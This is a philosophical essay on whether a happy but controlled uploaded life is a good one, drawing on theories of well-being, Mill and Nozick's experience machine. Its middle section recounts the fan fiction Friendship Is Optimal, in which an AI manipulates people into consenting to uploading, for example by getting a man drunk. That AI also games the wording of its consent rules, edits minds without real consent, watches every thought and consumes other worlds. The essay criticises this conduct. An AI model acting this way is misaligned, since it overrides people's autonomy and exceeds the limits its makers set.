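# Happiness, autonomy and the uploaded life: can a comfortable but controlled existence be a good one?

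## The choice between a mortal life and a controlled uploaded one

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure in which technicians scan a person's brain in great detail and run a model of it on a computer, so that the person, or a copy of the person, continues there. People who write about uploading have mostly treated it as a way to avoid death. But an upload, the mind running on the computer, would depend on the controller, whoever runs the machine, more completely than any prisoner depends on a jailer. The controller could decide what the upload sees, whom it meets and whether it ever stops running. A very long and happy life might therefore come with near-total subjection to someone else, and it is not obvious whether a sensible person should accept it on those terms.

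An organisation offers to upload a healthy woman of forty who can expect to live about forty more years. Her life on the computer would be happy, with friends, interesting work and no fixed end. In return, she would give up her body, which the scan destroys, and any say over the conditions of her new life. The organisation would decide what the world contains, who else lives there, what she may learn about events outside and whether she may leave. It means well and would keep its promise that she will be happy. Such a life is a gilded cage, meaning a comfortable life that someone else controls and that is hard or impossible to leave. If she refuses, she keeps her family, a job she partly likes and the freedom to make her own decisions within the usual limits, but she will face some illness and grief and die at about eighty.

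Adding up how well each year goes seems to favor the upload. If m is how well an average year of her mortal life goes, u is how well an average uploaded year goes, and T is the number of years the upload runs, then accepting gives her the larger total whenever u × T is greater than m × 40. With invented scores of 6 for a mortal year and 9 for an uploaded one, the mortal life totals 240, and the upload passes that in its twenty-seventh year. Even if an uploaded year were worth only a tenth of a mortal one, four hundred of them would equal the mortal total. As long as u is above zero, a large enough T gives the upload the larger total.

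Someone who wants to refuse therefore has a limited number of arguments. She can claim that u is zero or negative, or that it falls over the centuries. She can deny that years add up in this way, or that the being who enjoys them would be her. Or she can accept the calculation and say that it shouldn't decide the matter.

### How uploading would work

Uploading begins with scanning the brain. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes the method that many people expect to be feasible first, which is to freeze the brain, analyse it layer by layer, and record the neurons and their connections. Laboratories already do something similar with very small brains. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains how laboratories fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each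 section under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the stack, and people correct its mistakes. The process destroys the brain and produces a connectome, a complete map of which neurons connect to which.

A wiring map computes nothing until someone adds rules, so the second step is to build a model. The map gives the number of contacts between two neurons but, as Patrick Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, it doesn't show how strong each contact is, how long a signal takes to cross it or how excitable each cell is. The simplest models treat each neuron as a unit that adds up incoming signals, loses some of the charge over time, fires when the charge reaches a threshold and then starts again. To get the missing numbers right, Zanichelli and colleagues want recordings of the same brain's activity, made before the scan, so that modellers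 can tune and test the model against them.

The third step is to run the model. The computer updates every neuron in tiny time steps, feeds in signals from eyes and skin, and turns the output into movement, either in a robot or in a virtual world. In a virtual world, the upload sees and hears only what the controller's software supplies.

Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish a simulation, which matches a brain's output, from an emulation, which produces the same output from the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. The woman is being offered an emulation.

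Nobody is close to uploading a human being. Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. The 2024 map of a female fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and in September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of the male fly's brain and central nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walks, grooms and feeds, and said it had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one, but The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had not yet released the one new part, the link between brain model and body. The underlying brain model takes only its wiring and contact counts from a real fly. The rest is either another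 model's prediction or a single value for the whole brain, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) ("Can one run a brain from the map of its connections?"), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. Mineault says of the fly demonstrations that spread online after the September map that "we have not uploaded flies". The largest synapse-level map of human brain tissue covers about one cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons fully checked, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. They also report that no team has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time.

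### Whether the upload would be her

Even if the technology worked perfectly, there would still be the question of whether a person would survive being uploaded. Chalmers splits this into two questions, whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

Some philosophers hold that only living tissue can be conscious. Functionalists hold that the right causal organisation is enough, whatever the material. Chalmers sides with the functionalists and argues from a case of gradual uploading, in which tiny devices replace the woman's neurons one at a time. Each device does exactly what the neuron did, so her behaviour never changes. Her consciousness must then vanish at a single replacement, fade gradually, or stay. It is hard to believe that replacing one neuron could end her consciousness. Fading is odd too, since she might lose all colour from her experience and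 still sincerely insist that nothing had changed. By far the most plausible outcome is that her consciousness stays. The argument requires devices that duplicate a neuron's behaviour perfectly, which Chalmers concedes is a substantive assumption.

A conscious upload might still be somebody else. An identical twin who matched the woman molecule for molecule would have the same kind of mind, but if she were killed and the twin spared, she would still be dead. This copy objection is stronger if the scan leaves her brain intact. She would then get up from the table while the upload started running in the computer with memories of her childhood. Most people would say that she is the original and the upload is a copy. If so, it is hard to see how destroying her brain during the scan could turn the upload into her, since that would only remove the original.

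On the closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her, so the upload is her as long as no better candidate exists. Brown (2024), in *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, defends uploading on this basis. The drawback, which Chalmers notes, is that her survival would depend on something outside her, such as whether a body in the next room is still alive.

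Chalmers's own case for optimism rests on slow replacement. Suppose 1% of a person's brain is replaced each month for a hundred months. If she survives each month's change, she survives all hundred, because identity carries over from step to step. Anyone who denies this must say that some particular 1% kills her. Since the steps can shrink to single neurons, they would also have to wonder whether the everyday death of brain cells kills people. The process can then be sped up from months to hours to minutes, with her awake throughout and her stream of consciousness unbroken. At the limit the whole brain is replaced at once, and it is hard to say what difference of principle has arisen. Still, Chalmers is only reasonably confident that gradual uploading is survival, and he would hesitate before the instant, destructive kind. He thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages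 matter. A ship that gets new planks over the years remains the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch arguably doesn't count as that ship.

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue against this preference for gradual replacement. They imagine both procedures producing the same artificial brain, identical atom for atom, except that scanning builds it elsewhere and replacement builds it in place. They then link the two through an intermediate case in which every neuron is replaced at once. They argue that neither the new brain's distance from the old one nor the speed of replacement should decide whether the person survives. Both men belong to organisations that promote brain preservation or uploading, but that doesn't affect whether their argument is sound. If it works, it supports only the claim that either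 both methods preserve the person or neither does. A pessimist can accept that and conclude that slow replacement also kills, just less noticeably.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), on which this debate draws, concludes that what matters in survival is not identity but a relation he calls R, roughly the continuity of memory, intention and character. In one of his examples, surgeons put the two halves of someone's brain into two bodies, and both halves work well. The two resulting people can't both be identical to the original, since they are not identical to each other. Yet it seems wrong to call the outcome death, when each half on its own would have counted as survival. R, unlike identity, can hold between one person and two successors. On this view, the woman need not settle whether the upload is strictly her. If it remembers her life, carries on her projects and keeps her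 character, she has most of what she wanted from surviving.

Gäb (2023), in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, agrees that identity is not what matters but draws a much less comforting lesson. He cares whether a future being's experiences will be his own, as his current headache is, and not whether it has his memories. If a cable made your brain mirror everything in mine, you would see and feel what I do, but you would still be you. Sharing mental content therefore does not produce this "mineness", and nobody has a theory of what does, so anyone who uploads can only guess whether the upload's experiences will be theirs.

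Gäb nonetheless ends by saying that one should probably upload, because his imagined customer is dying in a hospital bed and has nothing to lose. The woman of forty has forty years to lose, and the philosopher Nicholas Agar has based a wager against uploading on this difference in stakes. None of these arguments settles the dispute, and philosophers polled on the closely related question of teletransportation have also split. The later cases assume that the person survives unless they state otherwise. This assumption favors the offer, but without it the choice would be whether to die so that a contented stranger may live, and the controller's power over the woman would no longer be relevant.

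### What makes a life go well

If she survives, the next question is how good the uploaded years would be for her. Philosophers call this her well-being or welfare, and they have three main kinds of theory about it.

Hedonism is the view that well-being consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. How the pleasure comes about matters only if it affects later pleasure. A hedonist considering the offer would ask whether the happiness is real and lasting, and could ignore the controller.

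Desire theory is the view that well-being consists in getting what one wants, or what one would want if well informed. These wants are often about the world rather than one's own feelings. If a person wants her friends to be fond of her, a convincing show of fondness doesn't give her what she wants. The theory is also hard to apply to a very long life. García-Barranquero (2021), in *Transhumanist Immortality*, observes that not wanting to die now, in present circumstances, does not amount to wanting to live forever. What she wants at forty may be a poor guide to what she would want after nine centuries, and the controller will have had all that time to influence her desires.

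According to objective-list theory, some things make a life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. Typical entries are knowledge, friendship, achievement and autonomy, and most lists also include pleasure. So an objective-list theorist can think the uploaded life lacks something important and still judge it better than the mortal one, if it has enough of the other goods.

Suppose the controller tells her that thousands of readers love her novel, when nobody has opened it, and she never finds out. A hedonist would say she has lost nothing. A desire theorist would say she has lost something if she wanted readers, not just the belief that she had them. An objective-list theorist who considers achievement and knowledge good in themselves would say she is worse off in both respects, even if she never cared about either.

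### What utilitarianism settles, and what it leaves open

Utilitarians need not tell her to accept, and non-utilitarians need not tell her to refuse.

Utilitarianism combines three claims. The first is that only consequences make an act right or wrong. The second is that consequences are good or bad only through their effect on well-being. The third is that we should add up everyone's well-being, counting each person equally, and choose the act with the greatest total. These claims don't define well-being, so a utilitarian may be a hedonist, a desire theorist or an objective-list theorist. The hedonistic version offers the quickest argument for accepting the uploaded life.

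The total also depends on how the offer affects people other than the woman. Her children lose their mother when she is forty, and the organisation gains a little more power with each person who signs. But a utilitarian has little reason to worry about the copy objection, because the upload's thousand happy years count just as much if it is a different person, provided that it is conscious. By the same reasoning, a utilitarian ought to prefer a scan that leaves her alive, since that would add the forty mortal years as well. The offer's value to her can therefore differ from what it adds to the world, and showing that it is good for one doesn't show that it is good for the other.

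People who reject utilitarianism can reject different parts of it and reach different conclusions. Those who deny that only consequences matter may think that nobody has the right to rule another person's whole existence, however well it goes, or that the person's informed consent settles the matter, even if the bargain is bad. Those who deny that only well-being matters may value truth even when it benefits nobody. Others may object only to adding up well-being, for instance because they give priority to the worst off or doubt that a thousand happy years are twenty-five times as good as forty.

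### Three things people mean by autonomy

Many objections to the offer appeal to autonomy, which can mean at least three things. The first is having worthwhile options, so a person with several has more autonomy than a person with one. The second is acting on one's own values, rather than values that somebody implanted or that one adopted for lack of alternatives. The third is not being under another's power.

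A person can have one kind of autonomy without the others. A nun in an enclosed order has few options but may live by her own values more fully than most people do. The slave of a kindly master may have varied and pleasant days without the master ever interfering, but nothing would stop him if he chose to. Philosophers call being subject to this unchecked power "domination", even if the power is never used. The woman's upload would still be dominated even if she had ten thousand occupations to choose from and sincerely loved her life.

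Her love for that life is weaker evidence than it looks because it may be an adaptive preference, one that a person forms by adjusting to limited options or to another's influence, as when someone stops wanting to travel because travel is impossible. A controller who designs every option she sees could shape her wants without directly altering her brain. In the cases that follow, unqualified "autonomy" means governing one's life by one's own values with real options, and "domination" refers to the problem of power.

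### Five questions

The same five questions apply to every case.

1. Is the person happy? If not, even a hedonist has reason to refuse, and the harder issues need not arise.
2. Is the life in contact with reality? The person may be living among real people and events, or among appearances that somebody has arranged, and may or may not know which.
3. Are the wants the person's own? Contentment counts for less if the controller, or a lack of alternatives, produced the wants that the life satisfies.
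4. Who holds power? It matters what the controller could do as well as what it does, and whether anyone can check it.
5. Is there an exit? The person might be able to return to another life, or to die, or neither. García-Barranquero asks whether an upload could commit suicide at all, and remarks that an immortal life without that possibility would be a prison. In the woman's case the scan has already destroyed the body she might have gone back to, so the only way out is deletion, and the organisation would have to agree to it.

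## Friendship Is Optimal: an offer of permanent happiness in a controlled world

In late 2012 a writer using the name Iceman published *Friendship Is Optimal*, fan fiction based on the children's cartoon *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*. The story contains nearly everything in the woman's offer, including a scan that destroys the body and a happy life with no fixed end. Unlike in her offer, the controller is an AI that understands people well enough to talk almost anyone into accepting.

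In the story, the toy company Hasbro hires a game studio to make an online game set in Equestria, the ponies' country. Hanna, the studio's head and a leading AI researcher, builds an AI called Celest-A.I. to run the game as the ponies' ruler, Princess Celestia. She gives it a single goal, to satisfy human values "through friendship and ponies". The AI can do this far better for people who live inside the game, so it invents uploading and tries to get everyone to emigrate. Most people do. A few decades later no humans remain outside, and the AI takes apart the Earth, and then other planets and galaxies, to build more computing hardware.

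### What the controller may do

Hanna wrote some limits into the AI, which fans have catalogued on the wiki TV Tropes. Celest-A.I. can't upload people without their consent, and it can't directly coerce them. The consent rule does constrain it, since the last man on Earth refuses until he dies and the AI has to let him. But Celest-A.I. obeys only the exact wording. The person has to say or write that they agree, but they don't have to understand what they are agreeing to or be fit to decide. When the AI wants Lars, a money-minded colleague of Hanna's, to agree, it gets him drunk. He has had one virtual beer, and the story hints that the machine put much more alcohol straight into his blood.

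The rule on changing minds is similar. Everyone who uploads becomes a pony, and the AI makes some alterations so that they can walk on four legs, know the local manners and find other ponies attractive. Anything further needs the person's spoken or written consent, and it must be something they want at a fundamental level. Lars has a wretched first month as a pony called Hoppy Times. He then learns that Celest-A.I. could have altered his brain to make him enjoy it, but that he would have refused if it had offered at the start. He asks why it didn't arrange things so that he would come to want the change, and realises from its stare that it has.

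Residents can't return to physical life because their bodies no longer exist. They don't age, and "dying" in the game means some pain and a trip to the hospital. Celest-A.I. lets some residents die permanently if they ask, but it makes the final decision and must be convinced that death would satisfy their values.

Residents live in "shards", versions of Equestria that the AI designs around one or more humans. Most of their neighbours are ponies whose minds it made to suit them. Before he uploads, a lonely young man called David falls for one such pony, Butterscotch, after defending her from bullies. When he arrives, Celest-A.I. gives her a full mind of her own and edits parts of her past, including the bullying.

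Iceman allowed other people to write stories in the same setting, and one of them, Chatoyance's *Caelum Est Conterrens* ("Heaven Is Terrifying"), describes uploading from the uploaded person's point of view. Its heroine, Síofra Aisling, is forty-six and hates her job in Berlin. The machine records her brain, freezes the empty body, shatters it and bags the powder for compost. It then discards most of the recording, on the grounds that all humans share that part, and runs what is distinctive about her on an improved general design. It also repairs old injuries, restoring the half of her sense of smell that she lost in a childhood bicycle crash. The result differs considerably from an emulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense. The pony who wakes up, Lavender Rhapsody, asks whether she is still herself. Celestia has her confirm that she remembers her old life, and this satisfies her, though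 a copy would have given the same answers.

Lavender can't remember her last minutes as a human, so she asks whether she said anything. Celestia first tells her that she said nothing, then that she stated her wish to emigrate in a clear and firm voice. Celestia needed that consent and is the only witness to it. She also monitors every thought of every resident. Lavender notices that, oddly, this doesn't seem threatening to her at all.

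### How good the life is

A hedonist would find little wrong with uploaded life. The food is astonishing, there is no illness, and the supply of friends and lovers is unlimited. Celest-A.I. measures satisfaction and awards points for it. An intellectual breakthrough earns David four times as many points as particularly good sex, and he wonders whether it can really make him four times as happy. If the scores are accurate, a year of uploaded life is much happier than a year of mortal life, and uploaded people can live for as long as the computer runs.

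Still, the AI aims to satisfy people's values rather than maximize their pleasure, so it leaves in some frustration where they want it. David would like to learn magic from scratch, so it lets him start out bad at it. A hedonist would presumably remove the struggle and adjust David to be just as pleased without it. The hedonist's approval also covers only the residents, but a hedonistic utilitarian has to count the alien species that Celest-A.I. destroys as it spreads because they don't fit its definition of "human". It isn't obvious whether this lowers total happiness, since Celest-A.I. uses their matter to run the minds of a great many happy ponies.

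Desire theory doesn't settle whether Lars's life is good, because he wants different things at different times. Before uploading, he thinks Equestria is for girls. After the change to his brain, he spends his days drinking and having sex and wants nothing else. If only what he wants at the time counts, he has one bad month and then gets what he wants for ages. Counting what he would want if well informed doesn't help much, because an informed Lars would have refused the alteration beforehand and would presumably endorse it afterwards. A desire theorist has to explain whether his earlier or later desires take priority, and why a controller should get credit for satisfying desires it can change to match what it provides.

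Some desires are also about the world outside. A resident may have wanted humanity to continue on Earth, or any life on other planets to be left in peace. Celest-A.I. frustrates both desires, and it controls what residents hear in Equestria. On most versions of desire theory, this frustration makes the resident's life go worse even if she never finds out about it.

An objective-list theorist would find more of the usual goods here than one might expect. Residents have real company, unlike the user of Robert Nozick's imaginary experience machine, whose companions are only appearances. In Chatoyance's version, many shards hold families and friends who uploaded together. Butterscotch has a mind and really feels affection for David. But Celest-A.I. made her to suit him and rewrote her memories, so it is hard to call theirs a friendship between equals. Achievement is similarly mixed. David's magic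 takes real effort, but the AI sets the difficulty and often lets people think they are winning. Residents can know a great deal, but only the AI can tell them what is happening outside.

Autonomy is the clearest loss. A resident may have more activities to choose from than anyone on Earth, which counts toward autonomy, but an AI she can't inspect has edited her values and has complete power over her. Whether that makes her life bad overall depends on how much autonomy matters. An objective-list theorist who treats it as one good among many could easily decide that the others make up for its loss.

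### Better than what?

The essayist Gwern Branwen's *MLP*, a review of the cartoon, reports that the story split its readers surprisingly evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a horrifying dystopia. The typical reaction, he says, is that Equestria would be hell but still better than our world today. This is consistent, since a refugee camp can also be better than the war outside it without being a good place to live. Someone who says she would emigrate prefers Equestria to our world, but she may not think that it is good or that Celest-A.I. treated her well in offering it.

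The ranking depends on what the woman of forty would otherwise have. Many of the first emigrants are terminally ill and must choose between Equestria and a few more weeks of life. Another, Rachel, is a girl who runs away from an abusive mother. It would be hard to tell Rachel or the dying that they should have stayed, but the woman of forty has far more to lose.

But Celest-A.I. can change that. As people emigrate, including those who did essential but unrewarding work, the world they leave behind gets steadily worse. Lars complains that his fortune is becoming worthless because there is less and less to spend it on. The woman would watch her friends go, and then perhaps her children. The AI can tip the simple sum of years in favour of uploading by raising u, the value of an uploaded year, or by lowering m, the value of a mortal one. Lowering m takes away the life she had without making Equestria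 any better.

It seems fairer to compare Equestria with the world as it would have been if the AI had left it alone. A company that drains a village's wells doesn't earn much gratitude for selling it water. But in the story, this other world may be terrible too. Other people are building AIs, and Celest-A.I. stops one, created by a depressed programmer, that is about to release a plague that forces every face into something like a smile. The story hints that Hanna foresaw most of what her AI would do and chose it as the best outcome available. A post on the science-fiction site Eldraeverse, also titled *Friendship is Optimal* (2016), argues that the humans got absurdly lucky compared with everyone else who might try to build such a thing, but that their AI should still have had tighter consent rules and some ethical constraints. Both points seem right. Hanna may have been justified in building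 Celest-A.I. if every alternative was worse, but that doesn't justify getting Lars drunk.

### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Celest-A.I. finds whatever will move each person. It can simply tell the dying the truth. With David it works on his loneliness, telling him that women at college chase a minority of "bad boys" and that people lied to him when they said women want a nice man. The story doesn't settle whether this is true, but the argument is very effective. In the comments under Chatoyance's story, Iceman accepted the criticism that his own Celest-A.I. talks to everyone in the same way, when it would adapt its voice to each listener.

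Philosophers disagree about where manipulation starts. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), argues that manipulation, unlike coercion, doesn't take away options but distorts how a person decides between them. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), stress that the manipulator secretly exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making. Telling a dying man that uploading will save him is not manipulation on either account, if it's true. Spiking Lars's drink is manipulation on both. David's case is less clear. He hears a reason and thinks about it, but the AI picked that reason because it would hurt.

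Celest-A.I. might reply that it means well, and that Lars really is happier as Hoppy Times. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) gives this defence some support. On his account, manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or feelings fall short of the standards the manipulator accepts for them, so a person who sincerely tries to make you see things correctly isn't manipulating you. But the AI knows that alcohol doesn't help anyone see things correctly, and it is trying to get Lars to say the word it needs, not to improve his thinking.

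The AI also interferes with people's options in the collapsing world outside, which is a different problem. Lars protests that arranging events until he has to agree amounts to coercion. Celest-A.I. answers that it isn't coercion by the definition in its program. It probably is coercion by Raz's definition, or something close to it, even though no single step involves a threat.

Persuasion in Equestria differs from the influence that parents, advertisers and friends always have on our choices. A person who decides to emigrate because her sister has gone is not obviously a victim, but her sister can't keep adjusting the rest of her life until she gives in. Under Equestria's consent rules, a refusal holds only until the next attempt, while an acceptance is final. Suppose that a woman has a 99.9% chance of refusing on any given day, independently of the other days. The chance that she is still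 refusing after ten years is 0.999 to the power of 3,650, which is under 3%. A persuader that keeps trying will therefore probably succeed, even if it isn't very good at persuading.

### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

Suppose the AI behaved better, and a sober, well-informed adult still wanted to sign. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) defends leaving competent adults alone unless they harm others, but it makes an exception for a man who sells himself as a slave. Mill argues that we normally respect a man's voluntary choices out of regard for his liberty, and because choosing something is evidence that he finds it desirable or at least bearable. A man who sells himself gives up all further use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him decide. Mill writes that freedom can't require that a person "should be free not to be free", so the law should treat the contract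 as void.

Mill also argues in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that people are usually the best judges of their own interests because they judge from experience. That presumption fails when someone decides now what will be best for them in the distant future and can't reverse the decision if experience goes against it. This exception applies even more strongly to uploading than to agreeing to become a slave, since nobody who agrees to upload has ever lived as an upload.

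Expert persuasion further weakens the argument for deferring to people's choices. Suppose that emigrating would suit half the population, and that under ordinary conditions 80% of the people it suits would accept, along with 20% of those it doesn't. Someone's acceptance then raises the chance that emigrating suits them from 50% to 80%. If Celest-A.I. can get 99% of both groups to accept, the chance stays at 50%, so a person's consent is no evidence that emigrating is good for them. Any remaining reassurance has to come from trust in the AI's goal.

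Mill's argument seems to apply to the upload because the resident of Equestria, like the slave of a kindly master, has lost any say over the arrangement itself. She can't dismiss the controller, stop it from reading her thoughts or leave without its agreement. A defender of the upload could answer that this isn't slavery, since she chooses her friends, work and adventures, and nobody forces her to labour. Mill's argument does seem weaker the more real choice she keeps within the world.

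Mill's remedy transfers less well. He wanted the law to refuse to enforce the contract, so that no court would send back a slave who walked away. Celest-A.I. doesn't need a court to keep Síofra. A judge could declare her agreement void, but her body would still be compost and she would still be running on the AI's hardware. The law could help only by acting before the scan, but stopping a competent adult from doing what she wants interferes with her much more than voiding a contract does.

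The main reply to Mill is that people bind themselves all the time. They enlist, take religious vows and sign thirty-year mortgages, and a person who could never make a binding commitment would be less free in an important way. Nozick thought, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), that a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery. Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), took seriously the idea that someone who is sovereign over her own life may give that sovereignty away, much as a state can merge into another. Death also ends liberty, so if the woman refuses, she will have none after the age of about eighty. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), took Mill's slavery passage to support interference that preserves a wider range of future freedom for the person. On that reading, a thousand years of partial freedom might count for more than forty years of ordinary freedom.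 A dying patient has almost no future freedom to protect, so the argument against signing is very weak in her case.

These replies do show, I think rightly, that permanence alone isn't enough to make an agreement void. <br>

But most of the familiar examples have features that an upload lacks. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and survive. He was pursuing his own aim, and his own men held him and untied him afterwards. Soldiers are eventually discharged. Feinberg also thought that when a choice is irreversible and so much is at stake, the state may demand very strong evidence that it is voluntary. He thought the state may refuse to enforce slavery contracts because mistakes are so likely. Under Hanna's rule, by contrast, a few words are enough to authorize the largest decision anyone could make.

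Better rules are easy to imagine. In the fictional *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), an upload has set terms in advance for anyone who runs him. They must get his permission before editing his mind, or have a recognised third party verify that the edit is necessary. The woman could ask for the same, along with a waiting period and an outside body with the power to inspect her world and to switch her off if she asks. But such terms can fail, because someone who depends on others for existence will agree to a lot. The FAQ says permission will be easy to get for most edits, since the upload wants to run at least as much as users want to run him.

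A further difficulty is that the continuity Parfit thinks matters in survival can weaken over a long life. After nine centuries, a resident may have so little in common with the woman who signed the agreement that signing it looks more like binding somebody else than binding oneself.

### What readers and the public think

Iceman wrote the story partly to draw attention to the risks of AI. According to TV Tropes, some fans had to be told that it was meant as cosmic horror, not wish-fulfilment. Early readers of Chatoyance's gentler version were often both delighted and uneasy. One wrote of being frightened without knowing why, and another asked whether it was wrong to share the heroine's excitement. Iceman later distinguished his AI from real ones in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), where he saw no theoretical reason to expect that the way developers train neural networks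 would create an inner agent with goals other than the training objective. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, agrees that language models differ from the goal-driven machines of the classic arguments, but warns that they pose risks of their own.

Fans of pony fiction are not a representative sample, and there has been little research on anybody else. Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, recruited 128 people online, with an average age of 41. Participants spent about 71 minutes on a website that told the stories of two fictional uploads using clips from the television series *Upload* and the video game *Soma*. Afterwards, 38% said they would upload if their body were dying, compared with just over a quarter of the 82 people in an earlier online study. Thornton and colleagues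 interpret this as growing support for uploading, but the later group had just spent over an hour with sympathetic characters, and there was no control group, so the clips may explain some or all of the difference.

Their findings on hopes and fears are more useful here. Participants ranked their top three hopes and top three fears from lists, with three points for first place, two for second and one for third. The top hope was being there for loved ones after death, with 165 points, compared with 98 for greater happiness and well-being. The top fear was mental abuse or torture, with 95 points, followed by life losing its meaning with 71. Hacking or loss of privacy and being just a copy each got 66, and ownership of one's mind got 64. Abuse, hacking and ownership all concern what somebody else could do to an upload, and together they got 225 of the 717 points, nearly a third. Participants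 also found living as an avatar in a virtual world, which is all Celest-A.I. offers, the least appealing form of existence.

Mou, Lan and Lu surveyed 462 Chinese adults aged 18 to 44 in the spring of 2023 for *Emerging Media Use and Acceptance of Digital Immortality* (2025). Most had a degree, and the average age was under 24. On a seven-point scale of acceptance, people who used a wide range of new media, such as chatbots and virtual reality, averaged 5.14, compared with 4.47 for those who mainly played video games and 4.28 for those who used little of either. The participants also described how they felt about several imagined futures. When the body died but the mind stayed online permanently, 38.5% of the feelings were negative, 33.7% neutral or uncertain and 27.8% positive. When people lived forever in a body, 67.2% were negative. One participant wondered whether somebody could steal,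 exploit or control a mind kept online.

Neither study covered a controller who is kind and keeps its promises, so we can't use them to estimate how many people would take the woman's offer. They do suggest that people care about having the option to die. In Thornton and colleagues' study, 41% preferred a fixed extension of life, whose length they would set themselves, and over a third preferred immortality. Some who chose the extension feared a "life sentence" with no option to die. One participant who feared death and liked the idea of living as long as possible wanted to do so only if they could choose to end that life.

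## The experience machine: whether happiness is all that matters

Many readers of *Friendship Is Optimal* accept that the ponies are happy but still think something is wrong with their lives. A hedonist would say these readers are confused, since a happy life can lack nothing except more happiness. The American philosopher Robert Nozick devised the standard test of this claim in *The Experience Machine*, a short passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines a machine that stimulates the brain to produce any experience its user wants. The user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and it seems to her that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years she comes out for a few minutes or hours to choose her next two years of experiences from a large library. While inside, she believes everything is really happening. Other people can plug in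 too, so nobody needs her to stay out. In a 1989 version, she goes in for life, and the machines come from friendly, trustworthy aliens.

The user of the experience machine chooses her own program, and the aliens want nothing from her. The case is useful for thinking about uploading because it separates loss of contact with reality from subjection to someone else's power. Lorenzo Buscicchi's *The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warns against picturing the film *The Matrix* instead. The machines in that film have enslaved humanity, and a viewer may object to the slavery rather than to the illusion.

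### Nozick's reasons for refusing

Nozick gives three reasons for not plugging in. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks that someone who has been in the tank for a long time isn't any sort of person. There is no answer to whether this "indeterminate blob" is brave, kind or witty, so he calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". Finally, the machine confines its user to a world no deeper than what people can construct, and many people want to stay open to contact with something deeper. Nozick thinks this explains why people argue so intensely about psychoactive drugs, which some regard as small experience machines and others as a route to a deeper reality.

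Nozick then imagines further machines to see what would still be missing. A transformation machine would turn you into the sort of person you'd like to be, but surely nobody would use it and then plug into the experience machine. A result machine would produce any result in the real world that you would have produced. It would satisfy a wish to make a difference, but it still seems to leave something out. Nozick is most disturbed by the machines' "living of our lives for us".

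The claim about the blob seems too strong. A kind woman is still kind while she sleeps, because of how she would treat people if she woke, and she could keep the same dispositions in a tank. But she would never again have anyone to be kind to, and after thirty years it would be odd to praise her for being kind.

Nozick gives a more persuasive example in his 1989 discussion. He asks whether we would wish our children a very satisfying life that depended on deceptions they would never detect. In this life, critics and friends only pretend to admire the children's work, their partners are unfaithful, and their own children secretly detest them. Few parents would wish for that. The example doesn't involve a machine, so the problem with such a life can't be that it is virtual.

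### The argument against hedonism

Nozick argues against the view that how a life feels is all that matters to the person living it. Hedonism is the best-known version of this view. Nozick's argument has five premises.

1. Life in the machine would contain more pleasure and less pain than the life a typical person has now.
2. If hedonism is true, a life with more pleasure and less pain is better for the person who lives it.
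3. Most people would refuse to enter the machine for life.
4. They refuse because they judge that life inside would be worse for them.
5. The best explanation of why so many people make this judgement is that it is true.

It follows that life in the machine is probably worse for the person, and that hedonism is probably false. But the argument isn't a proof. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most people value wealth, but that doesn't show that someone who doesn't is mistaken.

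Ben Bramble has attacked premise 1 by arguing that artificial companions are too crude to provide the pleasures of love and friendship. He also argued that a machine that hides from its users how they got there might replace them with somebody else, who would then get the pleasure. The usual answer is that Nozick stipulates a machine that works perfectly and a user who survives. That is a fair defence of a thought experiment, but the woman of forty can't assume that the organisation's computers will work.

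Fred Feldman has described a form of hedonism on which pleasure is worth more when the person takes it in something true. Two equally pleasant lives can then differ in value, so this view avoids premise 2. A hedonist who adopts it keeps the name but concedes most of what Nozick wanted, since something besides the feeling now matters.

Matthew Silverstein replies to premise 4 by arguing that pleasure shapes all our desires, so people who refuse the machine are still pursuing pleasure without realising it. This is hard to test, and people who knowingly turn down the more pleasant option seem to be counterexamples. A weaker version is plausible, in which some people refuse because the thought of the tank is unpleasant, much as people avoid dentists. Sharon Hewitt questions premise 5. She argues that we don't know where our immediate reactions to such cases come from, so we shouldn't treat them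 as reliable evidence of what is valuable.

Desire theorists usually think this dispute doesn't threaten their view, since most people want to live in the real world and the machine would frustrate that desire. But Bramble (2016), in an article also called *The Experience Machine*, doubts that their view is safe. Some people do want to plug in, and desire theory seems to imply that the machine would be good for them. Nozick himself thought a connection to reality matters whether or not we desire it.

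### What people choose, and why

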